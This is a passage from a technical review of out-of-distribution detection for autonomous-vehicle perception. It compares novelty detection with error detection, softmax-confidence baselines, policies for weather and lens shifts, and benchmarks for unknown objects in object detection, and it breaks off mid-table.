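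To test the claim on larger networks, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on correctly labeled features from both ImageNet and OOD images. No practical detector has this information. On difficult OOD sets, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method. That is too strong, because the oracle's boundary is flat, and a curved one might separate the same features better. But the result shows that the problem persists in networks trained on 1,000 classes.

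Even when the features do contain the difference, a detector cannot determine which of them matter for an object that nobody specified in advance. Li and colleagues reduced the features to their main directions of variation, chose the number of directions that worked best for each OOD set, and applied the Mahalanobis score to those alone. The score's AUROC rose by over ten points on average. However, directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD, a set built to isolate semantic shift, made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

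This is the most direct evidence against premise 2, because improving a detector for one kind of OOD data made it worse on others. The choice of directions used the OOD data, so the ten-point gain is not available in practice. Balachandran's corrected experiments support this step in another field. For four document classes the network had never seen, a linear classifier with OOD labels reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.99, while a detector using the same numbers without labels reached 0.82 to 0.91. Those numbers contained most of the information, but the detector did not weight them well.

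Li and colleagues conclude from these steps that using a classifier trained only on ID data for OOD detection is fundamentally flawed. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion: no such detector can guarantee good results on all new objects, because an unfamiliar input can still produce familiar features and a confident prediction. These detectors can still be useful on many new objects, as the near-OOD AUROCs above 80% show. A developer could therefore tune the detector on recordings of debris similar to the mattress and expect some benefit, but would have to check that this did not make it worse at detecting chains.

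### Far-OOD tests as a minimum screen

Far-OOD tests have a more modest use as a screen for obvious failures. If an OOD detector cannot flag a blank image, there is little reason to trust it to flag a mattress. This use does not require premise 2, because it involves drawing conclusions only from failures.

Such a screen is useful because many detectors fail it. Bitterwolf and colleagues built "unit tests", synthetic images that probe particular weaknesses, such as those a camera failure might expose. Surprisingly many detectors struggled with them, especially methods that worked well on natural images. *One Model, Many Behaviors* found that its 56 networks often differed more on extreme and synthetic images than on near-OOD data, so retraining a network could make a detector unreliable on inputs that look trivial.

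These failures matter in service because a camera can freeze, lose part of its image or return a single colour. But requiring every OOD detector to pass the unit tests might exclude those that are best at finding unknown objects, since detectors that did well on natural images did not always do well on the unit tests. A vehicle can also run several monitors at once, and a simple check of pixel values can catch a blank frame. It therefore makes more sense to apply the unit tests to the whole set of monitors than to each OOD detector alone.

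## Novel inputs and wrong predictions

Even an OOD detector that worked perfectly on both near-OOD and far-OOD data would protect a vehicle only if unfamiliar inputs were the ones the model gets wrong (premise 3). This premise conflates whether an input comes from another source with whether the model's answer to it is wrong.

### Two targets for a monitor

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call an input out-of-model-scope if the monitored model is wrong about it, wherever the input comes from. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ the correct one, the model's scope is

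$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

A perfect error monitor flags exactly the inputs outside $\mathcal{D}_f$, whereas a perfect OOD detector flags every input from another source, whether or not the model's prediction is correct.

| | Model is correct | Model is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ID | a pedestrian at noon, labelled "pedestrian": no flag under either target | a pedestrian at noon, half hidden by a van and labelled "car": flag only if the target is errors |
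| OOD | a car in heavy rain, labelled "car": flag only if the target is novelty | a mattress labelled "road surface": flag under both targets |

Detecting novel inputs and detecting wrong predictions call for different decisions in two cases. When the model makes a wrong prediction on an in-distribution input, a perfect OOD detector accepts it, which is a safety problem. When the model makes a correct prediction on a novel input, the detector rejects it, so the vehicle stops or slows unnecessarily. The second case cannot occur when the object belongs to a new class, such as a mattress, because none of the model's labels is correct for it.

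It is also hard to separate in-distribution inputs from OOD ones. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 photographs step by step, and a network that was right on 93.7% of the originals was still right on 80.4% at the second level and 55.2% at the third. Nothing in the images determines the level at which they become OOD. *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not* (Farquhar and Gal, 2022) criticises "difference in distribution" as a definition for similar reasons and splits OOD data into four types. Correct predictions are easier to separate from wrong ones, as long as people agree on the correct label.

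### A perfect OOD detector that misses errors

Guérin and colleagues tested how far the two targets diverge on common benchmarks. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers as ID data and paired each with nine OOD sets:

- three datasets of new classes
- three covariate shifts (brightness, blur and pixelation)
- three adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to make the network fail.

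With two network types, DenseNet and ResNet, the 27 OOD sets gave 54 test scenarios.

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector by flagging exactly the images they knew to be OOD, then counted how many of the network's errors it caught. For new classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of errors over 18 scenarios. The rest were errors on in-distribution images, which the detector accepted by design. Under covariate shift and adversarial attack, it caught a smaller share of errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

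This result involves no actual score, so the resizing artefacts in some OOD sets cannot have caused it. It follows from the network's error rates. If the network is wrong on a share $e_{\text{ID}}$ of $n_{\text{ID}}$ ID images and a share $e_{\text{OOD}}$ of $n_{\text{OOD}}$ OOD images, the perfect OOD detector catches this share of all errors:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{e_{\text{OOD}}\, n_{\text{OOD}}}{e_{\text{OOD}}\, n_{\text{OOD}} + e_{\text{ID}}\, n_{\text{ID}}}$$

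The share of inputs it flags that have wrong predictions is $e_{\text{OOD}}$. The table applies both formulas to the CIFAR-10 accuracies above, with equal numbers of ID and OOD images.

| OOD images | Network's error rate on them | Errors caught | Flags that point to an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| new classes | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| brightness, third level | 45% | 88% | 45% |
| brightness, second level | 20% | 76% | 20% |

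The figure of 93% makes the OOD detector look more useful than it would be on the road, because it depends on a test set with equal numbers of OOD and ordinary images, a mix no vehicle will see. Suppose again that one frame in 10,000 contains an anomaly, and that the model is wrong on every anomaly and on 1% of ordinary frames. It then makes about 101 errors in 10,000 frames, and a perfect OOD detector catches one of them. Most of the other 100 may be harmless, such as a parked van labelled "car", so the share of errors caught doesn't measure how much danger the detector removes.

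### Different rankings for different targets

A benchmark with the wrong target could still be useful if it ranked OOD detectors correctly. To check this, Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors on all 54 scenarios: the Mahalanobis score, softmax confidence, the energy score, softmax confidence and the energy score each combined with ReAct (which clips unusually large activations), and Outside-the-Box, which flags inputs whose features fall outside boxes drawn around the training features. They tested whether each pair of monitors differed consistently, once with novelty as the target and once with errors.

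The results depended on whether methods were tested on catching errors or OOD images. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way at catching OOD images. ReAct's benefit was clearest for catching errors.

This evidence is weaker than that from the simulated detector. Outside-the-Box has no adjustable threshold, whereas the other monitors ran at the threshold that best balanced recall and precision, so its high recall may partly come from flagging more inputs. The 54 scenarios also reuse three ID datasets, so they are less independent than the statistical test requires.

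The choice of target also affects how to build a monitor. A ResNet in these experiments misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. A monitor should treat those images as familiar if its target is novelty, but not if its target is errors. Leaving misclassified training images out when fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box raised its average recall of errors from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

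### How softmax confidence fared

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) noted that much OOD research is presented as a way to detect a classifier's failures but tests something else. They ran the same tests on scores from several research fields, using six image datasets. The tests covered ordinary test images, corrupted images, unseen subclasses of known classes (such as a new breed of a known animal) and new classes.

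The metric, AURC, is the error rate among the inputs that the monitor accepts, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better. It falls when the classifier makes fewer errors and also when the monitor rejects more of them. The tests with new classes excluded misclassified in-distribution images, because the usual procedure counts accepting them as correct.

The table gives AURC as a percentage for a vision transformer.

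| Training data | Test | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | ordinary test images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | unseen subclasses | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | new classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | new classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | ordinary test images | 8.6% | 18.8% |
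| iWildCam | unseen animals | 26.7% | 36.0% |

None of the published methods beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of test sets. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that OOD methods are superior almost only on far-OOD classes. Their results are slightly more favorable to the Mahalanobis score, which also beat softmax confidence on CIFAR-10's classes. On the wildlife photographs, the set in the table closest to field recordings, it did much worse than softmax confidence on both known and unknown animals.

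They also found that rounding errors have probably made softmax confidence look worse than it is. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, a confident network's largest probability often rounds to exactly 1, so those inputs can no longer be ranked by confidence. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for separating errors from correct answers was 94.9% with 64-bit numbers, 85.9% with 32-bit and 69.3% with 16-bit. A developer who runs a vehicle's network at low precision to save time would have to guard against this.

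Averly and Chao (2023) reached a similar result on larger photographs in *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection*. Like Guérin and colleagues, they used a model-specific definition, under which a monitor should accept an input if the deployed classifier labels it correctly and reject it otherwise. They tested five scores on a range of ImageNet classifiers, using eight datasets of new classes and four of covariate shift, and set each threshold to accept 95% of correctly classified in-distribution images. Softmax confidence was best at rejecting misclassified in-distribution images for every classifier, and generally best at separating correct from incorrect predictions under covariate shift. No score was consistently best on new classes.

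One of their comparisons shows that judging a detector by whether it flags novel images can penalise a better model. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renderings of known classes, a standard ResNet-50 classified 36% of images correctly and a CLIP version 61%. A detector based on softmax confidence accepted 72% of these images with the standard model and 92% with the CLIP version. If the goal is to flag every image in a new style, the detector looks worse with the CLIP version, even though that model makes far fewer mistakes.

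Newer scores beat softmax confidence on OOD benchmarks but not at detecting errors, and Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) offer an explanation in *ImageNet-OOD*. They tested nine scores on 13 network architectures and concluded that the newer ones gain mainly by flagging fewer misclassified ID images as OOD, and hardly at all by detecting more OOD images.

This effect can be large. A monitor that ranks every classifier error above every correct answer, but orders the errors at random, would be close to ideal for a vehicle. If the classifier is right on 76.2% of ID images, the monitor's AUROC on a benchmark of new classes would be only $0.762 + 0.238/2 \approx 0.88$, because each misclassified ID image it flags counts as a false alarm.

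Li and colleagues object that logit scores flag ambiguous ID images and pass new images on which the model is confidently wrong. Flagging ambiguous ID images is a fault in novelty detection, but it is often desirable in error detection because a model is more likely to be wrong on an ambiguous image. Passing confident mistakes on new images is a fault in both.

### A partial reversal in 2026

Two later papers repeat the finding. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) still describes softmax confidence as the best score across many datasets and architectures. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) states that elaborate alternatives rarely outperform softmax confidence and similar baselines. Both base this claim on earlier evaluations, so they add little independent evidence.

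The closest thing to a reversal is CANARY, which Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, built by adding a feature score to softmax confidence. Their starting point is that a single confidence number cannot register most changes in the features. CANARY removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, and measures how far the remainder lies from training images of the predicted class. It then converts this distance and the softmax confidence into percentiles, $s_r$ and $s_m$, and combines them:

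$$S_{\text{CANARY}}(x) = -\big[w \ln s_m(x) + (1-w)\ln s_r(x)\big]$$

The minus sign makes a high score mean "suspicious". The weight $w$ comes from ID validation images alone.

CANARY matched or improved on softmax confidence in 382 of 385 combinations of network and shift, across five networks. The largest gains came on natural shifts, such as photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, but many gains were small. In two versions of one transformer, AUROC rose by 0.42 points for the version with the weaker softmax confidence and by 0.08 points for the other.

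CANARY therefore disproves the claim that nothing predicts errors better than softmax confidence, but softmax confidence is its main component. Shin and Kim report that feature scores designed for OOD detection, when used alone, still predict errors less well than softmax confidence. They argue that much of what these scores measure is how well the classes separate, which softmax confidence already reflects. Averly and Chao had suggested in 2023 that combining the two might work best.

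All these experiments use image classifiers, and none uses road scenes. They are good evidence that detecting novel inputs is a different task from detecting wrong predictions, but weaker evidence about which score would detect a road model's errors.

### Errors that matter to the whole robot

*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) distinguishes a shift in the data from "functional uncertainty", which concerns where a particular model can be trusted. Even when the training and test distributions are identical, a model can fail on a rare input because it saw too few similar examples in training. Such a wrong prediction does not necessarily cause an accident.

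They then consider how an error affects the robot. In their example, a delivery drone's object detector misses a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed and a nearby tree. The bird is more novel, but the drone is likely to hit the tree. An error monitor that weights both misses equally is better suited to detecting this hazard than an OOD detector, but it still doesn't account for collision risk. Weighting errors by the harm they cause is a separate metrics problem.

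One missed detection may be tolerable, but a run of them is not, and errors tend to come in runs because a vehicle stays in the same weather for a whole trip. The system also needs a safe way to respond when an input is flagged. Sinha and colleagues point out that a drone that lands whenever its monitor raises an alarm might come down on a busy road. In Tempe, the vehicle had no useful response to the label "other".

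In *Task-Driven Out-of-Distribution Detection with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and Majumdar (2022) infer novelty from performance. They train a robot's control policy with a guaranteed bound on its performance in environments like those in training. If the robot violates the bound, that is evidence that its surroundings have changed in a way that matters for the task. This is a drawback for cars, because a car would have to drive badly before the evidence appeared.

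### The case for keeping novelty as the target

A test set built from a model's errors applies only to that version of the model, because retraining changes which inputs it fails on. A mattress, by contrast, remains a new object until someone adds it to the training data. Jaeger and colleagues note that a monitoring method that changes the classifier also changes the errors it is tested on, so it can score well by adding errors that are easy to detect.

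Most of the work in building an error set goes into collecting images and labeling them correctly, and both the images and the labels can be reused when the model changes. The developer only has to run the new model on them and mark the errors again. A novelty target also requires retesting, since most OOD detectors use the model's own features or logits. *One Model, Many Behaviors* found that the pairing of network and OOD detector explained more of the variation in results than the detector itself.

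It is also hard to score an answer when no known label is correct. Counting every answer to a new object as an error is consistent but crude, because labeling a mattress "car" then counts the same as labeling it "road surface". The objection is right about the label list, but it does not justify scoring by novelty instead, which also treats the two answers alike. It is better to define correctness by what the planner needs to know, such as whether the lane is blocked. "Car" is then an acceptable answer for the mattress, and "road surface" is an error that a monitor should catch.

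The strongest argument for flagging novel inputs is that a correct answer to an unfamiliar input may be luck. A model might label a shape in thick fog "pedestrian" because it is near a crossing, then fail to recognise a person standing elsewhere. In a large test, this luck averages out. If the model is right on 60% of such frames, a monitor that accepts them all lets through errors on the other 40%, which lowers its score. With only five foggy frames, the model has about an 8% chance of getting all of them right ($0.6^5$, assuming independent frames), in which case the monitor would appear to make no errors. When test data are this scarce, it is reasonable to treat unfamiliarity as a warning even if the model has made no mistake so far.

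Detecting novelty also has a use that doesn't depend on premise 3. Fleets record more than anyone can store or label, and a developer who wants to extend the list of known classes needs to find objects that aren't on it. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky defend new-class detection partly on this ground. Waiting for accidents would not supply the data, because failures of a reliable system are extremely rare even when its learned parts often err, as Sinha and colleagues note. A false flag does little harm in this setting, because it wastes a few seconds of an annotator's time rather than making a car brake on a motorway.

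## Whether covariate-shifted inputs should be flagged or handled

On the road, a false flag can make a car brake, so a developer has to decide whether rain or fog alone should raise one. A car in the rain still belongs to a known class, and the model may or may not label it correctly. Benchmarks and monitors follow three different policies on such inputs:

- *Flag all shift.* The OOD detector flags any input that looks different from the training data, because no test results cover it.
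- *Tolerate shift.* The OOD detector flags only new classes, and the perception model has to cope with unusual weather, light and cameras.
- *Error limit.* The OOD detector flags shifted inputs only where the model's error rate exceeds a limit that the developer sets.

| Condition | Flag all shift | Tolerate shift | Error limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light rain | flag | no flag | no flag if tests show few errors |
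| Dense fog | flag | no flag | flag if tests show many errors |
| Dirty lens | flag | no flag | flag if the dirt causes many errors |
| New city | flag | flag unknown objects only | undecided until someone tests the model there |

### Choosing a boundary

In the CIFAR-10 brightness experiment by Guérin and colleagues, the network's accuracy fell from 94% on the original images (level 1) to 80%, 55% and 38% at levels 2, 3 and 4. Nothing in the images marks the level at which they become OOD, so a developer has to choose one.

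Suppose a test contains equally many images from each level, and an OOD detector recognises the levels perfectly. The policies then lead to these results:

| Policy | Levels flagged | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag all shift | 2, 3 and 4 | 95% | 65% |
| Error limit of 25% | 3 and 4 | 80% | 35% |
| Error limit of 50% | 4 | 47% | 14% |
| Tolerate shift | none | 0% | 0% |

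Which row is best depends on what a missed error and a rejected answer cost, and the accuracy figures don't contain that information.

Strong shifts can also make the correct label doubtful. Guérin and colleagues ask whether one of their most heavily brightened pictures still shows a dog. If fog hides the car ahead from the camera, the car is still there, but no model, however robust, can find it in the image.

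### Flagging all shift

The best argument for flagging all shift is that test results apply only to the conditions tested. A developer who has measured a model's errors only on dry roads at noon has no evidence about its errors on wet roads at night, and a flag passes this information to the rest of the vehicle. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues raise the related objection that OOD research concentrates on new classes, although deployed systems encounter many kinds of anomalous input. Their benchmark, BROAD, covers five types of shift.

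Flagging works well for a dirty lens because the vehicle can clean it. *Let's Get Dirty* (2019) describes how detecting mud or water on the lens triggers a camera cleaning system, and shows that a single large water drop can strongly affect object detection and segmentation. A false flag may waste only some cleaning fluid.

Light rain is the worst case for flagging covariate shift. If the perception model still works in the rain, the flags it triggers are all false alarms, and they may last for the whole trip. They also hide other anomalies, because when an OOD detector already flags every frame, a mattress on the road produces no new warning. In a new city, the flags could continue until somebody retrains the detector.

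Taken literally, a policy of flagging covariate-shifted inputs would flag almost everything. Guérin and colleagues point out that only the training images are unambiguously in-distribution, since even ordinary test images require the network to extrapolate. Anyone who applies the policy still has to decide how different an input must be before it is flagged.

### Tolerating shift

Zhang and colleagues count a blurry image of a dog as in-distribution for two reasons. A person sorting dogs from cars would not mark it as unknown. Also, a system usually withholds or distrusts its answer on a flagged input, so flagging shifted images wastes whatever ability the classifier has to handle them. Under this policy, a detector operating in light rain should flag the mattress but not the rain.

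A benchmark that counts only unknown classes as OOD fails badly in dense fog. A car in fog belongs to a known class, so the benchmark counts no error when an OOD detector doesn't flag the image, even if the perception model misses the car. In several of the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Full Self-Driving had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The policy also depends on a clear distinction between new classes and new appearances, which the label list may not provide. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky give the example of a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. A cat is a new class for it, but if the classifier has in effect learned "animal" and "vehicle", the cat is just an unusual animal. Similarly, an auto-rickshaw in a new city is a new class if the labels are "car", "bus" and "truck", but only an unusual example if the label is "vehicle".

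### Setting an error limit

Guérin and colleagues offer a definition that fits the error-limit policy. They call a set of images OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a threshold that the user fixes. In their notation, where $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ the correct one, a set $G$ is OOD if

$$\frac{\left|\{x \in G : f(x) \neq \Omega(x)\}\right|}{|G|} > \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error limit. Unlike a monitor that aims to catch each wrong prediction, a monitor under this policy flags a whole condition, such as fog above a certain density.

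The advantage is that flags depend on what the model can do. Light rain and dense fog can get different treatment, and a more robust model needs fewer flags. The policy also makes explicit an unavoidable choice, which *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2024) describes as a trade-off between accepted performance and the handling of OOD samples. The paper studies this trade-off by rejecting segmentation outputs with a Mahalanobis score.

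But the policy needs labelled recordings from every condition, and a developer has none from a city where the vehicle has never driven. An average error rate can also hide serious errors. If 5% of the objects in foggy recordings are pedestrians, and the model misses 60% of them but only 1% of the other objects, its overall error rate is about 4%. A policy with a 5% limit would then not flag fog.

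Dirt on a lens creates a similar problem within a single image, because mud over the sky does less harm than mud over the lane. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) criticises standard image-quality scores for giving one number per image, without showing the type or location of the damage or the resulting risk to perception.

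A vehicle can combine several policies. A sensible combination would apply an error limit in conditions that the developer has tested and flag all shift in untested conditions, while a separate OOD detector for unknown objects tolerates shift. That detector would need to tell a new object from a new style.

### New classes in the same style

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD to test whether existing OOD detectors can do this. It has 31,807 images in 637 classes that ImageNet-1K lacks. The images come from ImageNet-21K, which also contains ImageNet-1K, so the two sets look alike. To avoid hidden ID objects, they removed broader and narrower terms for the known classes, such as "frozen dessert" for "ice cream", along with all living things. They then spent 26 hours selecting and checking the remaining classes by hand.

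On ImageNet-OOD, none of the newer scores among the nine tested beat softmax confidence by a full point of AUROC, averaged over 13 networks. On OpenImage-O, whose photographs come from a different source, ViM beat softmax confidence by 4.3 points and a version of ASH beat it by 5.5. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM no longer had a lead and ASH was 0.3 points behind softmax confidence. The two OOD sets also differ in their classes, so image style may not explain the whole change.

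In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues compared images of new classes (ImageNet-OOD) with renderings of known classes (ImageNet-R). They divided each dataset into 100 groups by each image's distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K photograph, measured with a separate network trained without labels on other photographs. At similar distances, the energy score, ViM and ReAct detected the renderings better than the new classes, while softmax confidence showed no significant difference. The result depends on how the network measures distance, but it suggests that the first three scores are more sensitive to a change of style than to a new class.

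A photograph of an ostrich, one of ImageNet-1K's known classes, shows how little change is needed. A ResNet-50 recognised the bird with nearly 100% confidence, and the image ranked as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD on all four scores. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on the ostrich, the network still recognised it with 98% confidence.

| Score | Share of ImageNet-OOD that scores as less familiar than the zoomed ostrich |
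| --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 95% |
| Energy | 84% |
| ViM | 62% |
| ReAct | 61% |

ViM and ReAct would flag this correctly labelled ostrich at a threshold that flags 75% of ImageNet-OOD. This is one illustrative image, but a vehicle's camera records a comparable change whenever the vehicle approaches an object.

### OOD detectors on untrained networks

Yang and colleagues also ran seven OOD detectors on five ResNet-50 networks with random parameters. An untrained network has learned no distribution, so they argue that a well-behaved detector using such a network should score an AUROC of about 0.5 on any dataset.

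The detectors scored about 0.5 on ImageNet-OOD, but they tended to flag heavily blurred images as OOD and rated noisy images and renderings as more familiar than ordinary photographs. Blur and noise therefore affect the detectors' OOD scores even when the network has learned nothing about objects.

The argument is weaker for the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores. Both compare an image with stored features of the training images, so they have a reference distribution even if the network is untrained, and detecting blur is a legitimate result. Still, the experiment shows that a good AUROC on blurred images is no evidence of learned recognition.

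### Full-spectrum evaluation

OpenOOD's full-spectrum test applies the tolerance policy. It keeps the same OOD datasets but also counts corrupted, restyled and re-collected images of known classes as in-distribution.

The near-OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than 10 points on ImageNet-1K in this test.

| Method | Standard near-OOD AUROC | Full-spectrum near-OOD AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 76.0% | 60.8% |
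| SHE (compares features with those of training images) | 73.8% | 61.2% |
| GradNorm (measures the size of the network's gradients) | 73.0% | 62.7% |
| MOS (sorts the classes into groups during training) | 72.9% | 66.2% |

The order of the four methods is exactly reversed. MOS had the smallest drop of all methods in the comparison. Training the classifier on distorted images with AugMix also helped, raising SHE's full-spectrum result to 69.7%, the best that Zhang and colleagues found.

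Yang and colleagues ran a harsher version, using only shifted images as the ID data and ImageNet-OOD as the new classes. On sketches of known classes, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 46% and the nearest-neighbour score 26%, which means that a sketch of a known object scored as more unfamiliar than a photograph of a new one about three times out of four under the nearest-neighbour method.

Full-spectrum scores are hard to interpret as a measure of safety, because the classifier gets many of the added images wrong. The standard ResNet-50 classified 76% of clean ImageNet images correctly, but only 54% of the full-spectrum ID images. To get a perfect score, an OOD detector would have to accept the 46% that the classifier got wrong. If a set counted as OOD whenever the classifier's error rate exceeded 25%, the whole full-spectrum ID set would be OOD.

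### Evidence from driving scenes

In 2024, researchers in Linz tested OOD detectors on camera-based driving scenarios with sensor degradation, lens contamination, bad weather and motion blur, and found weaknesses in every detector. Even single-pixel changes, like those from an ageing sensor, notably altered the detectors' performance. A dead pixel should rarely matter to a perception model, so a detector this sensitive could become unreliable before the model does.

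In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) aim to flag all shift. Their monitor extracts features with a large pretrained vision model and estimates how probable those features are, given training images of street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. The best version uses features from Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text prompts, and estimates their probability with a normalizing flow, a network that maps the features to a Gaussian distribution.

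The table gives the share of frames that this version flags when 95% of new Cityscapes frames pass.

| Test frames | Share flagged |
| --- | --- |
| Simulated light fog | 64% |
| Simulated dense fog | 100% |
| Simulated raindrops on the lens | 98–100% |
| Real fog | 92% |
| Real snow | 96% |
| Real night scenes | 98% |
| Real rain | 65% |
| Real obstacles on the road (Lost and Found) | 84% |

The monitor reacts more to drops on the lens than to rain in the scene, which is useful if the flag starts a cleaning system. But it would also flag nearly every frame from dusk to dawn. The monitor scores whole frames, so in the obstacle test it could be responding to the unfamiliar street instead of the object. Without a control of obstacle-free frames from the same streets, the obstacle result may be too favourable.

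The same monitor flagged nearly every frame from the Indian Driving Dataset, which shows both unfamiliar streets and new kinds of objects. Keser and colleagues then ranked these frames by familiarity and checked how well segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes labelled them. For a network with a ResNet-50 backbone, the mean overlap between predicted and true regions was 43.6% on all frames and 49.4% on the most familiar quarter, while mean accuracy per class rose from 62.8% to 65.2%.

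The familiarity score therefore contains some information about errors, but a vehicle would have to reject three frames in four to gain six points of overlap. The monitor also doesn't use the perception network's outputs, so it cannot measure how well that network performs. It flags the same frames whether the network is a ResNet-101, with an overlap of 45.9% on the Indian frames, or a smaller network with 34.2%.

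### How the policy changes the ranking

Keser and colleagues also tested seven older OOD detectors on a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. The table below shows five of them, including the best and worst of the seven in every column. "Inserted objects" are objects that a generative model added to Cityscapes frames.

| OOD detector | AUROC, dense fog | Foggy frames flagged at 5% false alarms | AUROC, inserted objects |
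| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GradNorm | 0.98 | 94% | 0.45 |
| Entropy (how evenly the model spreads its probability) | 0.64 | 10% | 0.61 |
| ODIN | 0.59 | 7% | 0.56 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.57 | 12% | 0.49 |
| Energy | 0.49 | 1% | 0.50 |

GradNorm ranks first when all shifted inputs should be flagged, but last when fog should be tolerated, because its flags on foggy frames then count as false alarms. It also ranks last on inserted objects, though it had the best AUROC of the seven methods on real obstacles, at 0.80. The energy score has the fewest false alarms in fog, but only because it flags almost nothing; it flagged 3% of the frames with real obstacles.

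ViM and softmax confidence provide a cleaner comparison because both have an AUROC of 79.8% on ImageNet-OOD against clean ImageNet images. Yang and colleagues set each score's threshold to flag 75% of the new-class images, then counted how many correctly classified images it also flagged.

| Score | Clean photographs | Corrupted images | Renderings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 18% | 54% | 42% |
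| ViM | 22% | 85% | 69% |

On corrupted images, ViM leads by about 32 points if the benchmark requires flagging them and trails by the same margin if it requires accepting them. Under an error limit, the result depends on how often the classifier is wrong on images with each type of corruption.

The same reversal may explain why distance-based scores do well in one recent driving benchmark. *A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems* counts three weather changes and four adversarial attacks as OOD, and finds that distance-based detectors perform best overall. In the ImageNet-OOD experiments, which count shifted images as ID, two distance-based scores, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour, are near the bottom. How shifted images are labelled is only part of the explanation, since both scores also did poorly in those experiments when the ID images were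 clean, and the two studies used different networks and data.

Researchers could make such results comparable by using one threshold and reporting the share flagged in each of four groups: ordinary inputs, shifted inputs that the model gets right, shifted inputs that it gets wrong, and inputs from new classes.

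## Unknown objects in object detection benchmarks

Those four groups consist of whole images, but a vehicle usually relies on an object detector to find individual objects within a frame. Premise 4 of the inference from benchmark to road is that results on whole images also hold for objects on roads. The most common benchmark for object detectors ignores every object that the detector misses, although it seems suited to testing this premise.

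### How the benchmark counts boxes

Du and colleagues published this benchmark in 2022 together with VOS, a method that trains an object detector on synthetic outliers. The test has five steps:

1. Researchers train an object detector on Pascal VOC (everyday photographs with 20 labelled classes) or BDD100K (driving scenes).
2. They run it on new images from the same dataset and on OOD images from COCO and OpenImages, two large photo collections. The OOD images are supposed to contain no object of a known class.
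3. The object detector discards all boxes below a confidence threshold, which the researchers choose to suit the known classes.
4. An OOD detector scores each remaining box, for example by softmax confidence or by the Mahalanobis distance of the features inside it.
5. Every box on an ID image counts as ID and every box on an OOD image as OOD. AUROC and FPR95 compare the scores of the two groups.

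The protocol does not require labels for the unknown objects, because any box with a known label must be wrong if the image shows no known object. Wilson and colleagues tested SAFE this way.

Object detectors learn to treat everything outside their label list as background. If an object detector draws no box around a mattress, the OOD detector does not score it, and it does not count toward AUROC or FPR95. For example, if the OOD images show 100 mattresses and the object detector draws boxes around only ten, AUROC is 100% as long as the OOD detector scores those ten as more unfamiliar than every ID box, although a vehicle would get no warning of the other 90.

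*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) found that Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, often drew no box at all. When trained on BDD100K, it drew none on 59% of the OpenImages pictures and 45% of the COCO pictures. When trained on Pascal VOC, it drew none on 27% and 36%, respectively. Training with VOS lowered these shares by only three to six percentage points.

The remaining boxes may not cover the unknown object either. In one example from the paper, the object detector misses camels and wrongly reports a car. An OOD detector that flags this "car" gets full credit, even though the camels remain undetected.

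### Metrics for a street scene

Montoya and colleagues count overlooked objects with metrics from open-set object detection, a related field whose models learn an extra "unknown" class. These metrics require labelled boxes around the unknown objects. A predicted box matches a labelled one if their overlap is at least half of the total area they cover.

Each of the $N$ labelled unknown objects then has one of three outcomes. The system flags it as unknown, gives it a known label, or ignores it because no box matches it:

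$$N = n_{\text{flagged}} + n_{\text{mislabelled}} + n_{\text{ignored}}$$

Unknown recall $R_U$ is the share of unknown objects that the system flags. Normalised open-set error (nOSE) is the share that it gives a known label. Unknown precision $P_U$ is the share of flagged boxes that match an unknown object, where $n_{\text{false}}$ is the number of flagged boxes that do not:

$$R_U = \frac{n_{\text{flagged}}}{N}, \qquad \text{nOSE} = \frac{n_{\text{mislabelled}}}{N}, \qquad P_U = \frac{n_{\text{flagged}}}{n_{\text{flagged}} + n_{\text{false}}}$$

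Consider a street without cars or people, in which five unknown objects are lying or standing around.

| In the scene | Object detector | OOD detector | Outcome |
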